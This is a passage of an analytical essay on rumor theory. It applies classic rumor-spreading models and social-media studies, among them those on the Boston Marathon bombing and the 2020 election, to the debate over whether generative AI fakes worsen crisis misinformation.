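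This way of counting makes it easy to change the rules. Duan and Ganesh (2020), in *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour*, let people keep calling until they have had k failed calls. Each person who hears the rumor then accounts for k + 1 calls, and the equation becomes x = exp(−(k + 1)(1 − x)). If everyone stops after two failed calls, only 6 percent of people never hear the rumor. If everyone stops after three, 2 percent never hear it.

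In all these versions, the rumor stops because spreaders keep reaching people who already know it. This complicates the fifth prediction of the classic theories, that rumors fade when the matter is settled or loses importance. If a rumor's circulation falls on the day a ministry publishes a denial, the denial may have worked, or most people may already have heard the rumor.

Neither model has a term for importance or ambiguity. An obvious way to add importance is to assume that people are more willing to pass on a rumor about something serious. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez study a version in which a spreader tells the rumor with probability p, and one who finds that the other person already knows it stops spreading it with probability α. When the rumor spreads by phone calls, p changes only the speed. If people pass the rumor on half the time, it still reaches 80 percent of them but takes twice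 as long. Changing α also changes how many people hear the rumor. If spreaders stop only half the time, the peak share of people spreading the rumor rises from 31 to 45 percent, and the share who never hear it falls to 6 percent. So in this model, importance widens a rumor's reach only if it makes people more likely to keep spreading the rumor after meeting someone who already knows it.

Starting a rumor from many accounts at once also helps less than one might expect. Hayes describes a result by Selma Belen and Charles Pearce that the more initial spreaders there are, the larger the share of other people who never hear the rumor, up to a limit of 37 percent. This happens because the spreaders soon run into one another and stop. The total number of people who never hear it still falls. If half the population starts out spreading the rumor, 30 percent of the other half never hear it, which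 is 15 percent of everyone. But a campaign that posts the same clip from a thousand fake accounts would get much less than a thousand times the reach of one account. In simulations by Rifà, Vicens and Cozzo (*Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models*, 2025), extra spreaders could lengthen or shorten a rumor's life, depending on where in the network they were.

The simple models ignore, among other things, that people know their neighbors and relatives better than random strangers, and that they forget things. *Theory of Rumour Spreading in Complex Social Networks* (2008) adds spreaders who lose interest on their own. Without that change, even a very dull rumor will usually take off, because at the start nobody has heard it and nearly every call succeeds. With it, a rumor fails if its spreaders lose interest before recruiting an average of one new spreader each.

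### What new versions do to this brake

All of this assumes there is one rumor and that people recognize it when they hear it again. With generative AI, somebody can post a new video of the same supposed explosion every few minutes. If people treat each new video as news, those who had stopped talking about the explosion have something to talk about again.

In the extreme case, people treat each version as a separate rumor. The chance of missing any one version is 0.203, so the chance of missing all three of three unconnected versions is 0.203³, or less than 1 percent.

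Rifà and colleagues work with a less extreme assumption. In their model stiflers turn back into ignorants at a rate δ, and if the rumor spreads fast enough, it never dies out. They had forgetting in mind, but a new video could have the same effect on someone who remembers the old one perfectly well. In the simplest case, where spreaders make one call per unit of time and stop after one failure, their equations imply that the share of people spreading the rumor settles at

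y = δ / (1 + 2δ)

If people are ready for the story again after the time it takes to make ten calls, δ is 0.1. About 8 percent of the population is then spreading the rumor at any moment. The rumor dies out if δ is 0, as in the original model.

Not all models give variation this effect. *Rumor Evolution in Social Networks* (2011) includes "modifiers", who revise the rumor before passing it on, but a spreader who meets somebody with a different version still becomes a stifler because the two versions are so similar. On that assumption, a hundred AI-generated videos of the same explosion would count as one rumor.

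Whether classic rumor theory predicts the spread of cheap fakes probably depends on what changes from one version to the next. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) observes that different people can describe one event in ways that have different implications. People will often reply "seen it" to a second angle on the same burning tower. But a video that seems to show who fired the missile that started the fire is a new story, and people who have already talked about the fire are the most likely to want it.

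The models also put no limit on how many rumors a person has time to spread. Three versions of a rumor can each reach 80 percent of the population only if everyone has time for all three. Critics of the alarm about AI fakes think it is mistaken because it ignores this limit on people's time.

### The argument that demand and attention set the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Their argument about quantity goes roughly like this:

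1. A larger supply of misinformation makes people consume more of it only if it used to be scarce, or if some people wanted more than they could find.

2. It was not scarce. It already cost very little to make, it is rarely behind a paywall, and a great many false posts go unnoticed.

3. Few people were going without. The details of a false story matter less than the broad narrative it supports, so anyone who wants such a story can easily find one that will do.

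4. A post has no effect unless somebody sees it, and people can pay attention to only so many things.

5. Generative AI is unlikely to make people want more misinformation, and it does not give them more time to look at it.

They conclude that a larger supply of misinformation will do little to increase its spread. As evidence that demand matters, they cite studies showing that the average internet user sees very little misinformation and that a small, very active group consumes most of it. Everyone has access to the same material, but people in this group differ in having low trust in institutions or strong partisanship. Conspiracy theories are also available online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt ones.

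They make a similar argument about quality. Photoshop has long made it possible to produce convincing pictures, but people who spread misinformation often didn't bother to make them. Reliable publishers can use AI too, and people see far more of their content than misinformation. The researchers estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation.

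That estimate implies that misinformation would have to become much more appealing to do much harm. If people see 20 reliable items for every misleading one, misinformation makes up about 5 percent of what they see. Doubling its appeal would raise this to about 9 percent. People would still see ten reliable items for every misleading one, but the share of misinformation would have nearly doubled.

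In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested the claim that fakes were already cheap by examining 78 uses of AI that *Wired* had collected from elections around the world in 2024. Half of them weren't meant to deceive anyone. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. Sometimes a simple cut is enough, as when the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said that his opponent would not win and somebody edited out the "not".

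This is good evidence that cost did not stop anyone from making a single important fake, such as the recorded call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote. It is weaker evidence about large numbers of fakes, because a few hundred dollars per clip is a lot for someone who wants a hundred. The estimates also leave out the time it takes to make a fake. A campaign can wait two days for a voice actor, but a fake about which buildings fell in an earthquake would be too late by then, because most people would already know.

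*Generative Propaganda* (2025) questions whether cost, quality and distribution are the main constraints. It describes influencers and political consultants who make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because secretly smearing a rival could lead to legal action or ruin their reputation. Whether their material spreads depends heavily on the social context. Cheaper tools change little for people with a reputation to protect, though people who post anonymously have less to lose.

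For crisis media, the most doubtful step in the argument is that few people lacked the content they wanted. Someone who wants to read that the other party is corrupt can choose from thousands of existing stories. But a man whose sister lives below a dam wants to know whether it has broken tonight, and he can't learn that from an old story. Shibutani's theory starts from this kind of unmet demand for news.

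Simon and Altay (2025) partly allow for this in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, which updates the argument with a focus on elections. They accept that AI-generated content could matter more where little other information is available, and that flooding becomes a concern when people are very unsure whom to trust. Even then, they see no reason why AI-generated content should do better than authentic content. In the first hour of a disaster, however, there may not be any authentic content. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that their view of demand may fit best in close, polarized elections where both sides already reach voters easily. Most of the evidence about how little misinformation people see comes from rich democracies with competitive news media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge.

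### Volume

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) argues the opposing case, that cheap tools let more people make fakes and let each person make thousands of variants, test which ones get a reaction, and overwhelm the moderators and journalists who have to check them.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two sides can disagree about volume. Suppose there are 10 false items about an event and 90 others, and the false items increase to 100. If people look at items at random, false items rise from 10 percent of what they see (10 of 100) to 53 percent (100 of 190).

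But people and algorithms pick out the items they find most appealing. Suppose that the appeal of each item follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most items are dull and a few are very good. The expected appeal of the best of n items is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This is 2.93 for 10 fakes and 5.19 for 100, so the tenfold increase makes the best fake less than twice as appealing.

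Whether this supports Simon, Altay and Mercier depends on what else there is to watch. If the 90 other items follow the same distribution, each of the 190 items is equally likely to be the most appealing, so the chance that a fake is the most appealing is again 53 percent. The extra fakes make little difference only when a much more appealing item is available. Suppose a trusted broadcaster has a live report from the scene with an appeal of 8. The chance that at least one fake is more appealing rises from 0.3 to 3 percent. If the best genuine item is instead a vague official statement with an appeal of 3, the chance rises from 40 to 99 percent.

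So the same flood of fakes could be nearly harmless on the third day of a disaster and very effective in the first hour. The exponential distribution also assumes fairly mild inequality in appeal. If appeal is more unequal, with rare items that are hugely successful, additional attempts help more. They help less if the new fakes are near copies of one another, since a hundred similar videos count as fewer than a hundred separate attempts.

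### Tailoring, speed and whole contexts

Ferrara also argues that AI lets people fit fakes to their audience. Neighboring groups might see different stories, each playing on that group's fears, and a correction may never reach the people who need it. Simon and Altay reply that tailoring has been disappointing so far. They cite experiments in which messages written by GPT-4 persuaded people, but messages tailored to the individual were no more persuasive than generic ones. Delivering each message to the right person also still costs money.

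GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a more basic problem with applying those experiments to crises is that they concern political opinions, which are hard to change. Simon and Altay also cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. A fake video of a collapsed bridge only has to persuade people that a bridge has collapsed, not change their politics. For such a video, useful tailoring means showing the right bridge in the right weather, with a local accent in the background.

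Speed matters for the same reason. Someone can generate a video of the bridge while rescuers are still on their way. The skeptics make a good point in reply: finding an old video of another bridge is just as fast, so AI saves time only when the old video isn't good enough.

Ferrara's broadest objection is that AI can fake the whole setting in which people judge a claim. It can support a false picture with "witnesses" who have a consistent history on several platforms, corroborating documents, and accounts that answer questions. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong authorized large transfers after a video meeting with apparent senior colleagues, whom fraudsters had fabricated from public recordings. But the employee was following apparent instructions from the boss, which isn't much like deciding whether to believe a stranger's video.

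In reply, Simon and Altay emphasize sources. A low-quality phone video from the BBC will convince more people than a polished one from an unknown account, because they trust the BBC to have checked it. Simon and Altay also note that investigators can look for pictures of the same event from other angles and compare them with eyewitness accounts. A forger can now fake the other angles too, but can't as easily produce neighbors for a reporter to interview. This defense works well for a campaign rally, but much less well in a city where the phones are down and reporters can't get in.

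### Recycled footage as a comparison group

Both sides can point to recycled media. Reusing old footage was nearly free long before generative AI, so researchers can use recycled media as a comparison group to see how people behave when fakes cost almost nothing but can't be made to order.

A recycled video and a synthetic video of the same missile strike could appear on the same night. The strike would matter equally to viewers of either video, the official information would be equally poor, and both videos would have cost little to make. If the synthetic video regularly spread further in such pairs, low cost couldn't explain the difference. Synthetic videos might spread further because they fit the claim better.

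The economist Joshua Gans writes in *AI and election misinformation* that in the past someone could only assert that Joe Biden had said something terrible, which people might dismiss as hearsay, but now they can make a recording of him saying it. Recycled footage can't do this unless Biden once said something similar. But plenty of old footage can pass for a missile strike at night, so AI should offer little advantage there. According to Interaksyon's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, fact-checkers covering India's 2024 election thought that cheap fakes and deepfakes could be equally convincing.

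People choose which kind of fake to make, so the comparison is less clean than an experiment. They will tend to reuse footage when something suitable exists and generate it when nothing does, so synthetic media may accompany stranger or more specific claims. Recycled footage can also be checked in a way that synthetic footage can't. A reverse image search may show that a video said to be of today's explosion was already online in 2015, which proves the claim false. A synthetic video has no earlier original to find, so it might circulate longer than a recycled one even if people found both equally convincing at first.

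The synthetic share of fakes also can't show, on its own, whether AI has added to the total. Suppose a past event drew 100 fakes, all recycled. If a similar event now draws 50 recycled and 50 synthetic fakes, people have switched tools and the total is unchanged. If it draws 100 of each, AI has doubled the total, but the synthetic share is still half. Simon and Altay expect some switching, since a propagandist who can make a convincing deepfake in minutes has less reason to settle for a crude edit. Cheap fakes still far outnumbered AI-generated ones in 2024, but a rising synthetic share since then wouldn't by itself refute their argument.

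### When a picture no longer settles the question

Gans was describing viewers who don't know what AI can do. Those who do know have to decide how much to trust a picture, and cheap fakes can change that decision even when the picture is genuine.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how. This illustration also uses invented numbers. A woman hears that a refinery near her is on fire and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is true. If it is true, there is a 50 percent chance that she will see a picture of the fire. If it is false, there is still some chance, f, that she will see a fake one. After seeing a picture, her belief should be

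(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × f)

When fakes are rare and f is 0.02, this is 0.1 / 0.116, or 0.86. When f is 0.4, it is 0.1 / 0.42, or 0.24. The same rule gives her belief if no picture turns up:

| Chance of a fake if there is no fire | Belief after seeing a picture | Belief after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 86% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |

In the top row she learns a good deal whatever she sees, but in the third row she ends up close to the 20 percent she started with. The refinery and the official statements about it are the same in both cases, but the evidence in the third row leaves the question more open, so ambiguity, in Allport and Postman's sense, is higher.

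The basic law treats ambiguity as given. Donovan had already objected that people often create ambiguity by arguing about a rumor, but in this example it can come from people who have never heard of the refinery. Every fake picture of a flood or an air raid gives viewers a reason to raise f for the next picture they see. Forgers also have more reason to fake events that many people care about. If they do, ambiguity tends to rise with importance, and the law's two terms are no longer independent.

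More pictures won't necessarily help. When f is 0.02, a picture is 25 times as likely to appear if there is a fire as if there isn't. When f is 0.4, it is only 1.25 times as likely, so it would take about 15 independent pictures to shift her belief as far as one did when f was 0.02. If one person generated all 15 in an afternoon, they aren't independent, and she may have no way of knowing that they came from the same person.

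The calculation also assumes that she knows how common fakes are. If f has risen to 0.4 and she still thinks it is 0.02, she will be 86 percent sure of a fire when she should be 24 percent sure. This suggests that a convincing fake will seem to remove ambiguity while people still trust pictures, but will raise it once they have learned not to. The classic theories left open which effect a fake would have.

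People can also be too distrustful. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a viral claim held that photos of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris must be fake because the crowd wasn't reflected in the side of her plane. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd and that thousands of people had been there. Ferrara worries that societies may come to discount all digital evidence, which would make it easier for officials to deny things they had done.

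Simon and Altay think this outcome is unlikely, because people don't judge all pictures alike. The woman could use an f of 0.4 for unknown accounts and 0.02 for a newspaper she trusts, and the newspaper's picture would be as strong evidence as before. They also note that staged photographs and Photoshop caused similar fears and that people adapted. Evidence about trust was limited when they wrote, though a small German experiment had found that seeing a deepfake made people rate media in general as less credible.

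This kind of doubt can also do only limited damage to somebody who reasons carefully. In the bottom row of the table, pictures are worthless, and the woman is back at 20 percent, where she would be if cameras didn't exist. The students whom Allport and Postman questioned about Pearl Harbor were in roughly the same position, with few pictures to help them choose between the official report and the rumors.

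## Studies of rumor on social media before generative AI

From about 2010, researchers could download tweets and read what people had written minute by minute during an earthquake or a terrorist attack, so they no longer had to plant a rumor or rely on people's memories. But tweets included no direct measure of anxiety, so the first researchers to test classic rumor theory on Twitter (now X) had to infer anxiety and ambiguity from the wording.

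### Reading anxiety and ambiguity from tweets

After an earthquake struck Haiti on January 12, 2010, Twitter users claimed that UPS would ship any package under 50 pounds to the country for free and that airlines would fly medical workers there for free. The companies denied it. *An Exploration of Social Media in Extreme Events* (Oh, Kwon and Rao, 2010) examined 962 English-language tweets with the hashtag #haitiearthquake from the first ten days. Two students sorted the tweets into categories, most of which came from a scheme for analyzing online discussions of rumors. The study used emotional tweets as a measure of anxiety and tweets that cited a source, such as CNN or the Red Cross, as a measure of unambiguous information.

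The researchers sorted the tweets by time and divided them into four groups of 240. The first two groups covered about 27 hours, and the last two covered more than a week. The share of tweets with a source rose from the first group to the second, and the share of emotional tweets fell from the second to the third. Oh and colleagues concluded that credible information had calmed people and so helped suppress rumors.

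The evidence for this is weak, mainly because they never counted rumors. Their emotional category also included grief ("My soul is deeply sad"), which isn't apprehension about a bad outcome. Emotion may also simply fade after the first day or two. They divided the tweets into four groups because that produced a significant difference, after finding none with three groups or five. Trying several divisions makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

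A 2013 study by Oh, Agrawal and Rao counted rumors in tweets about three crises: the 2008 terrorist attacks in Mumbai, Toyota's 2010 vehicle recalls and a 2012 shooting spree in Seattle. The dissertation version appears in *Three Essays on the Role of Social Media in Social Crises*. Student coders read 3,500 tweets about each crisis. They counted a tweet as a rumor if it was on topic, made a claim about a person, object or situation, and gave no source or evidence. They also recorded which of five other features each tweet had. The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds that a tweet was a rumor, with the other features held constant.

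| Feature of the tweet | Mumbai | Toyota | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or doubtful source ("source ambiguity") | 4.24 | 4.52 | 4.00 |
| Author personally involved in the event | 1.70 | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| Fear or apprehension ("anxiety") | 1.41 | 1.59* | 1.30 |
| Questions or doubts about the content ("content ambiguity") | 1.11* | 1.21* | 0.90* |
| Message addressed to a particular user | 0.33 | 1.15* | 0.89* |

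*Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

For Mumbai, the fitted model is

odds of being a rumor = 0.256 × 4.24ˢ × 1.70ᵖ × 1.41ˣ × 1.11ᶜ × 0.33ᵈ

where each exponent is 1 if the tweet has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. A tweet with none of the features has odds of 0.256, which is a probability of 20 percent. A doubtful source raises the probability to 52 percent, and anxiety alone raises it to 26 percent. (The researchers describe a tweet with a doubtful source as 4.24 times as likely to be a rumor, but that figure applies to the odds. The probability rises about two and a half times.)

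The result for sources is partly circular, so it supports the role of ambiguity less strongly than it appears to. The coders' definitions of a rumor and of a doubtful source both depended on a missing source. If the coders had applied these definitions strictly, they could not have classed any tweet with a clear source as a rumor. The 20 percent figure shows that they used some judgment, but the overlap must still have inflated the result.

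The measure of content ambiguity identified people who asked questions, such as how many attackers the police had caught, but Allport and Postman used the term for a property of the evidence. Everyone tweeting about Mumbai faced the same confusing evidence, including people who made assertions instead of asking questions, so comparing tweets within one crisis can't show whether a more ambiguous crisis produces more rumors.

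Comparing the three crises comes closer to a test. Rumors made up 35 percent of the tweets about Mumbai, 32 percent of those about Toyota and 19 percent of those about Seattle. Coders found anxiety in 22, 2 and 16 percent of the tweets, respectively. The Toyota recalls produced nearly as large a share of rumors as the Mumbai massacre, with hardly any expressed anxiety. Oh, Agrawal and Rao interpret this as evidence that rumors in a business crisis arise mainly from poor information. Three events are too few to establish that, but they suggest that people can produce many rumors without sounding frightened.

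### Three rumors after the Boston Marathon bombing

On April 15, 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) followed three false rumors through 10.6 million tweets collected over the next six days.

The largest rumor began with a true report by NBC News that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user wrote that the victim was a girl who had been running in the marathon. Within minutes, another user added a photo of a girl in a race. The photo was recycled media, an authentic picture of a different race, and required no more than an image search. Starbird and colleagues counted 90,668 tweets that spread the story and 2,046 that corrected it, a ratio of 44 to 1.

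The change from spectator to runner resembles what Allport and Postman called assimilation, since people expect a child at a marathon to be a runner. But the distortion happened almost at once, whereas in the laboratory chains it built up over many retellings. People then passed on the new version in thousands of slightly different tweets.

In the second rumor, users accused Sunil Tripathi, a missing university student who had nothing to do with the attack and had died weeks earlier. Speculation stayed at a few tweets a minute for hours. Then, just before 3 a.m. on April 19, somebody claimed that police had named Tripathi over their radio, and tweets accusing him jumped from 40 to 4,690 per ten minutes. Shortly before 7 a.m., the FBI named the real suspects, and within a few hours the accusations had nearly stopped. This fits the fifth prediction, that rumors fade when the matter is settled.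 But corrections had begun to outnumber accusations before the FBI's announcement, and gaps in the data make it hard to say how much of the decline the announcement caused.

The third rumor was that the US government had staged the bombing as a false flag attack. It drew only 3,793 supporting tweets, but it returned after police had identified both suspects and caught the surviving one. An FBI announcement would not persuade someone who thinks the government did it.

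Starbird and colleagues wanted to know whether a crowd corrects itself. An earlier study of the 2010 Chile earthquake had found about as many tweets denying false rumors as affirming them. In Boston, even the Tripathi rumor had five accusations for every correction.

### What happened to people's doubts

*Could This Be True?* (Starbird, Spiro and colleagues, 2016) compared how people expressed doubt about three rumors from Boston and three from December 2014, when a gunman held 18 people hostage in a café in Sydney. Coders marked whether each distinct tweet affirmed the rumor, denied it or did neither, and separately whether it expressed uncertainty. Some people hedged with words like "apparently" or "unconfirmed", and others speculated or asked questions.

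The share of tweets expressing uncertainty ranged from 2 percent to 43 percent. The lowest figure was for an unverified story about a man who had planned to propose to his girlfriend at the finish line before the bombs killed her. Almost everyone who tweeted it stated it as fact. Doubt also didn't separate true rumors from false ones. In Sydney, 23 percent of tweets expressed uncertainty about a true report that a hostage had phoned a radio host, the same share as for a false report that the gunman was wearing explosives.

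Tweets often expressed less doubt as a rumor grew. Around 70 percent of the early tweets about Tripathi expressed some uncertainty, compared with 13 percent after the claim about police radio. For the false flag rumor, the share fell from 73 percent in the first wave to 14 percent on the last day of data collection. Similarly, people in the chain experiments with the worm-meat rumor had passed on the claim more reliably than their doubts about it.

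The two Boston cases may have different causes, though. People accusing Tripathi thought they had new evidence from the police, so it made sense for them to sound surer. No comparable evidence turned up for the false flag theory. Perhaps people who were merely curious about it lost interest, while those who were convinced kept tweeting. Totals don't show whether people changed their minds or different people were tweeting.

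Another difficulty is that a third of the uncertain tweets were leading questions, such as whether Tripathi was one of the suspects, followed by a link. Such a tweet might express honest doubt, or it might be a way to accuse somebody and escape blame later. Starbird and colleagues point out that coders often can't tell a leading question from an open one without guessing the author's intentions.

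### What a post leaves out

The problem of intentions affects every test of anxiety and belief that relies on posts. In the Boston collection, 56 percent of the tweets were retweets, which may contain none of the sender's own words. A retweeted bomb warning looks the same in the data whether the sender believes it or, like the people in Donovan's internet newsgroups, half believes it and thinks it worth passing on anyway. It also looks the same whether the sender is terrified or calm.

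People who saw a rumor and ignored it usually leave no record. To learn whether belief makes people share, a researcher needs to know what both the sharers and the non-sharers believed. Pezzo and Beckstead could ask their subjects about rumors they had kept to themselves as well as ones they had repeated, but a researcher who has only tweets can't. Testing the second and third predictions, about anxiety and belief, therefore requires surveys or experiments as well as posts. Researchers could combine archived tweets with surveys of the people who wrote them, as Oh, Agrawal and Rao recommended.

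Private conversations are missing too, including the phone calls and text messages in which frightened people are most likely to warn their families. During the Mumbai attacks, people used tweets addressed to one person mainly to ask whether friends were safe, to share their fears and to chat. These tweets were much less likely than others to contain rumors, but that is weak evidence of what the same people told their families on the phone.

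### Fitting evidence to a frame

In a later lecture, *A Spotlight on Rumors* (2025), Starbird gave a more general account of how people reach wrong conclusions together. She described rumors as a by-product of collective sensemaking, in which people try to understand an uncertain event by combining evidence with frames. A frame, in the sense she takes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, is a mental structure that people use to judge which facts matter and how they fit together.

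In the Boston photographs, for example, two men near the finish line wore similar clothes and carried heavy backpacks. Someone who assumed that terrorists had attacked the marathon could see two possible terrorists, while someone who assumed that the government stages attacks could take an emblem on a cap as proof that the men were Navy SEALs. The photographs were authentic, and a better picture of the backpacks would not have settled the disagreement. Starbird later said in a talk that people are misled by "faulty frames" as well as by bad facts (reported in Pistorius, 2026, *From online rumors to participatory disinformation*).

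Much of this is compatible with Shibutani, who also thought people make sense of events together. But he expected a group in mild excitement to drop explanations that didn't fit. Starbird distinguishes ordinary sensemaking, in which people may do that, from conspiracy theorizing, in which they decide on the explanation first and then look for evidence to support it. If some of that evidence turns out to be false, they can replace it and keep the explanation.

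Frames also help explain why equally ambiguous evidence leads different people to different rumors. The basic law predicts the amount of rumor but not its content. But frames carry the same risk as a very broad notion of ambiguity. If a researcher infers a person's frame from the rumor they shared, the frame will always seem to explain the rumor. To avoid this, the researcher would have to find out what people expected before the event, for instance by reading their posts from the preceding months.

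### How far true and false stories spread

Studies of single crises can't show whether false rumors generally spread further than true ones. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, each consisting of an original tweet and its retweets. Fact-checkers had investigated every story. The top 1 percent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, according to Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018).

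A difference of that size at each step can produce a much larger difference in reach. Suppose each tweet of a true story leads to an average of 0.5 retweets, each of those to another 0.5, and so on. The average cascade then contains 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 tweets. If a false story gets 70 percent more retweets at each step, or 0.85, the average cascade contains 1 / (1 − 0.85), or nearly 7. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander later reanalyzed the Twitter data and found that the other differences in shape largely disappeared when they compared true and false cascades of equal size. So false stories seem to spread in the same way as true ones, but with more retweets at each step.

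In the terms used here, Vosoughi and colleagues compared rumors that proved false with ones that proved true. Fact-checkers rarely investigate a claim that nobody doubts, so the true stories in the data were mostly ones that had looked questionable, and the data wouldn't include ordinary news such as a routine report of a train accident. Since both kinds of rumor had raised doubts, the result can't show how ambiguity itself affects spread.

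False stories were more novel than true ones, and Vosoughi and colleagues suggested that this partly explains why they spread further, because people prefer to share new information. The basic law of rumor has no term for novelty, though Shibutani's theory allows for it, because people who want news have little use for what they already know. Automated accounts, or bots, spread true and false stories at the same rate, so false stories spread further because of what people chose to share.

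They also found that replies to false stories expressed more fear, disgust and surprise, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The fear doesn't confirm that anxiety spreads rumors, because people reply after reading a story, so the story may have caused the fear. The people who reply also aren't necessarily those who retweet.

False political stories spread further than false stories about terrorism or natural disasters. In a research brief with the same title, Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false political stories reached more than 20,000 people nearly three times as fast as other false stories reached 10,000. This can still fit the theory that importance drives rumor, even though a flood threatens lives and a politician's gaffe doesn't, because importance depends on the audience. A flood in one county matters most to the people who live there,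 whereas national politics concerns users everywhere. A rumor could therefore interest every household in a small town and still get few retweets in total.

Reach also depends on who posts. Lee, Agrawal and Rao found in *Message diffusion through social network service* (2015) that an account's number of followers, how quickly people reacted and whether a tweet had a hashtag all affected how far tweets spread after the Boston bombing. If two people post the same claim about the same event, the one with a much larger following will usually reach far more people, even though the claim's importance and ambiguity are the same.

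### Rumors that come back

Most of the rumors in these studies rose sharply and then fell. After the Haiti earthquake, half of the tweets in the sample appeared in little more than a day. But researchers who follow a rumor for only a week can mistake a pause for the rumor's end. Data collection for the Boston study stopped after six days, while the false flag rumor was still circulating.

In 2014 Adrien Friggeri and colleagues published *Rumor Cascades*, a study of thousands of rumors on Facebook. They found the rumors by looking for posts with comments that linked to Snopes, a fact-checking site. Rumors passed through longer chains of people than other shared posts did, and large cascades kept growing while hundreds of people added such links. The researchers also followed rumors that users copied and pasted as text. These became popular in bursts, and different versions tended to dominate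 different bursts.

In *The diffusion of misinformation on social media* (2018), Jieun Shin and colleagues followed 17 popular political rumors on Twitter for 13 months around the 2012 US presidential election. False rumors tended to return several times, often with altered wording, but true ones did not. Partisan websites revived old rumors by repackaging them as news, and influential users then brought them to Twitter.

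Rumor theory can explain some of this. A true rumor can end when somebody confirms it and it becomes accepted fact, but a denial can end a false one only if people trust it. An approaching election also makes old accusations against a candidate important again. Shin's group found that rumors kept returning until the tension around their target had gone, which fits the role Allport and Postman gave to importance.

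The picture of a shark on a flooded highway, which recirculates in one hurricane after another, is an even easier case. The picture is old, but the claim that a shark is swimming through Houston today is different from the claim that one swam through New Jersey in 2012, because each storm raises a new question about a new place. Counting every appearance of the picture as the return of one rumor would make the theory look worse than it is. The same applies to other recycled media, since people can attach a new rumor to a file that is years old.

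The false flag rumor is a problem for the theory. It concerned a single event, and the evidence had become clearer since the rumor began. According to Starbird and colleagues, many of its later peaks came with links to new articles making the same accusation. Somebody had supplied new material, but no new event had made the original question more uncertain. The simplest mathematical models don't allow for these later peaks either, because in these models people who have stopped spreading a rumor never start again.

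So the prediction that settled rumors fade needs to be narrower. An answer should make a rumor circulate less among people who accept the answer, as long as nobody gives them a reason to reopen the question. As the mathematical models showed, a drop in posts isn't enough to establish that this has happened. A better sign is that the same rumor doesn't spread when someone reintroduces it.

### Rumors that people build on purpose

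Classic rumor theory assumes that people pass on rumors mostly because they want to know what is going on. Starbird later studied cases in which some participants seemed to have other motives. In what she calls participatory disinformation, politicians, influencers and ordinary users produce misleading stories together, often without anyone coordinating them.

The main example in *A Spotlight on Rumors* comes from the US presidential election of November 2020. For months, Donald Trump had said that the election would be rigged. On election day, voters in several places posted that polling stations had given them Sharpie pens, that the ink had bled through, and that they feared their ballots wouldn't count. Officials in Arizona explained that the ballots were designed for such pens, but the posts continued and grew more suspicious, until people were claiming a deliberate plot against Trump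 voters. Accounts with few followers started the story, and influencers then reposted it to much larger audiences, sometimes as a question so that they couldn't be blamed if it was false. Eventually Trump's two adult sons shared it.

A voter looking at a blot of ink fits Rosnow's theory quite well. She is uncertain and worried, the outcome matters to her, and she has heard for months that someone will try to cheat. But an influencer with a million followers can gain attention from her story whether or not it is true, and may gain more if nobody settles the question. Donovan had argued that people discussing a rumor often create the ambiguity themselves. Starbird adds that leaders encourage suspicion in advance, while their audiences supply the incidents that seem to justify it.

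How much this damages the theory depends on what made the rumor take off. It began to spread widely just after Fox News projected that Joe Biden would win Arizona, which made a spoiled ballot there matter much more. The basic law would predict a jump in spread at that point. But influencers with large followings were also pushing the story then, which could explain the same jump, so the timing alone can't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare complaints that a large account happened to repost with similar ones from the same evening that it didn't.

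Evidence that people acted in bad faith is also mostly indirect. Starbird's team listed accounts that had gained many retweets while spreading ten or more different false claims of election fraud. Someone who spreads that many false claims is at least careless, but could be a sincere partisan who expects fraud everywhere. Sometimes there is better evidence. In 2017, Twitter identified accounts run by a Russian organization, the Internet Research Agency, and Starbird's group recognized some of them from its own study of arguments about police shootings, in which they had posed as Americans on both sides.

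Even so, Starbird doesn't want to replace the word "rumor" with "disinformation". People can call something a rumor without judging whether it is true or what its spreaders intend, and Spiro and Starbird warn that officials lose credibility if they label something misinformation and it later turns out to be true, or at least possible. They also think rumors can be valuable when an institution, such as a company that has caused pollution, has a reason to hide information. In the slides *Returning to Rumoring*, Starbird argues that using the word "rumor" treats the public as people who may have something to contribute, which helps build trust.

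The two researchers' checklist for judging whether a rumor is likely to go viral has ten factors. It includes uncertainty and significance, from the basic law, and distrust of official sources, from Shibutani. The older theorists left out other factors on the list, such as novelty, whether people can add their own evidence, and whether the rumor has reached accounts with large audiences. One factor is how compelling the evidence is, specifically including photos and videos.

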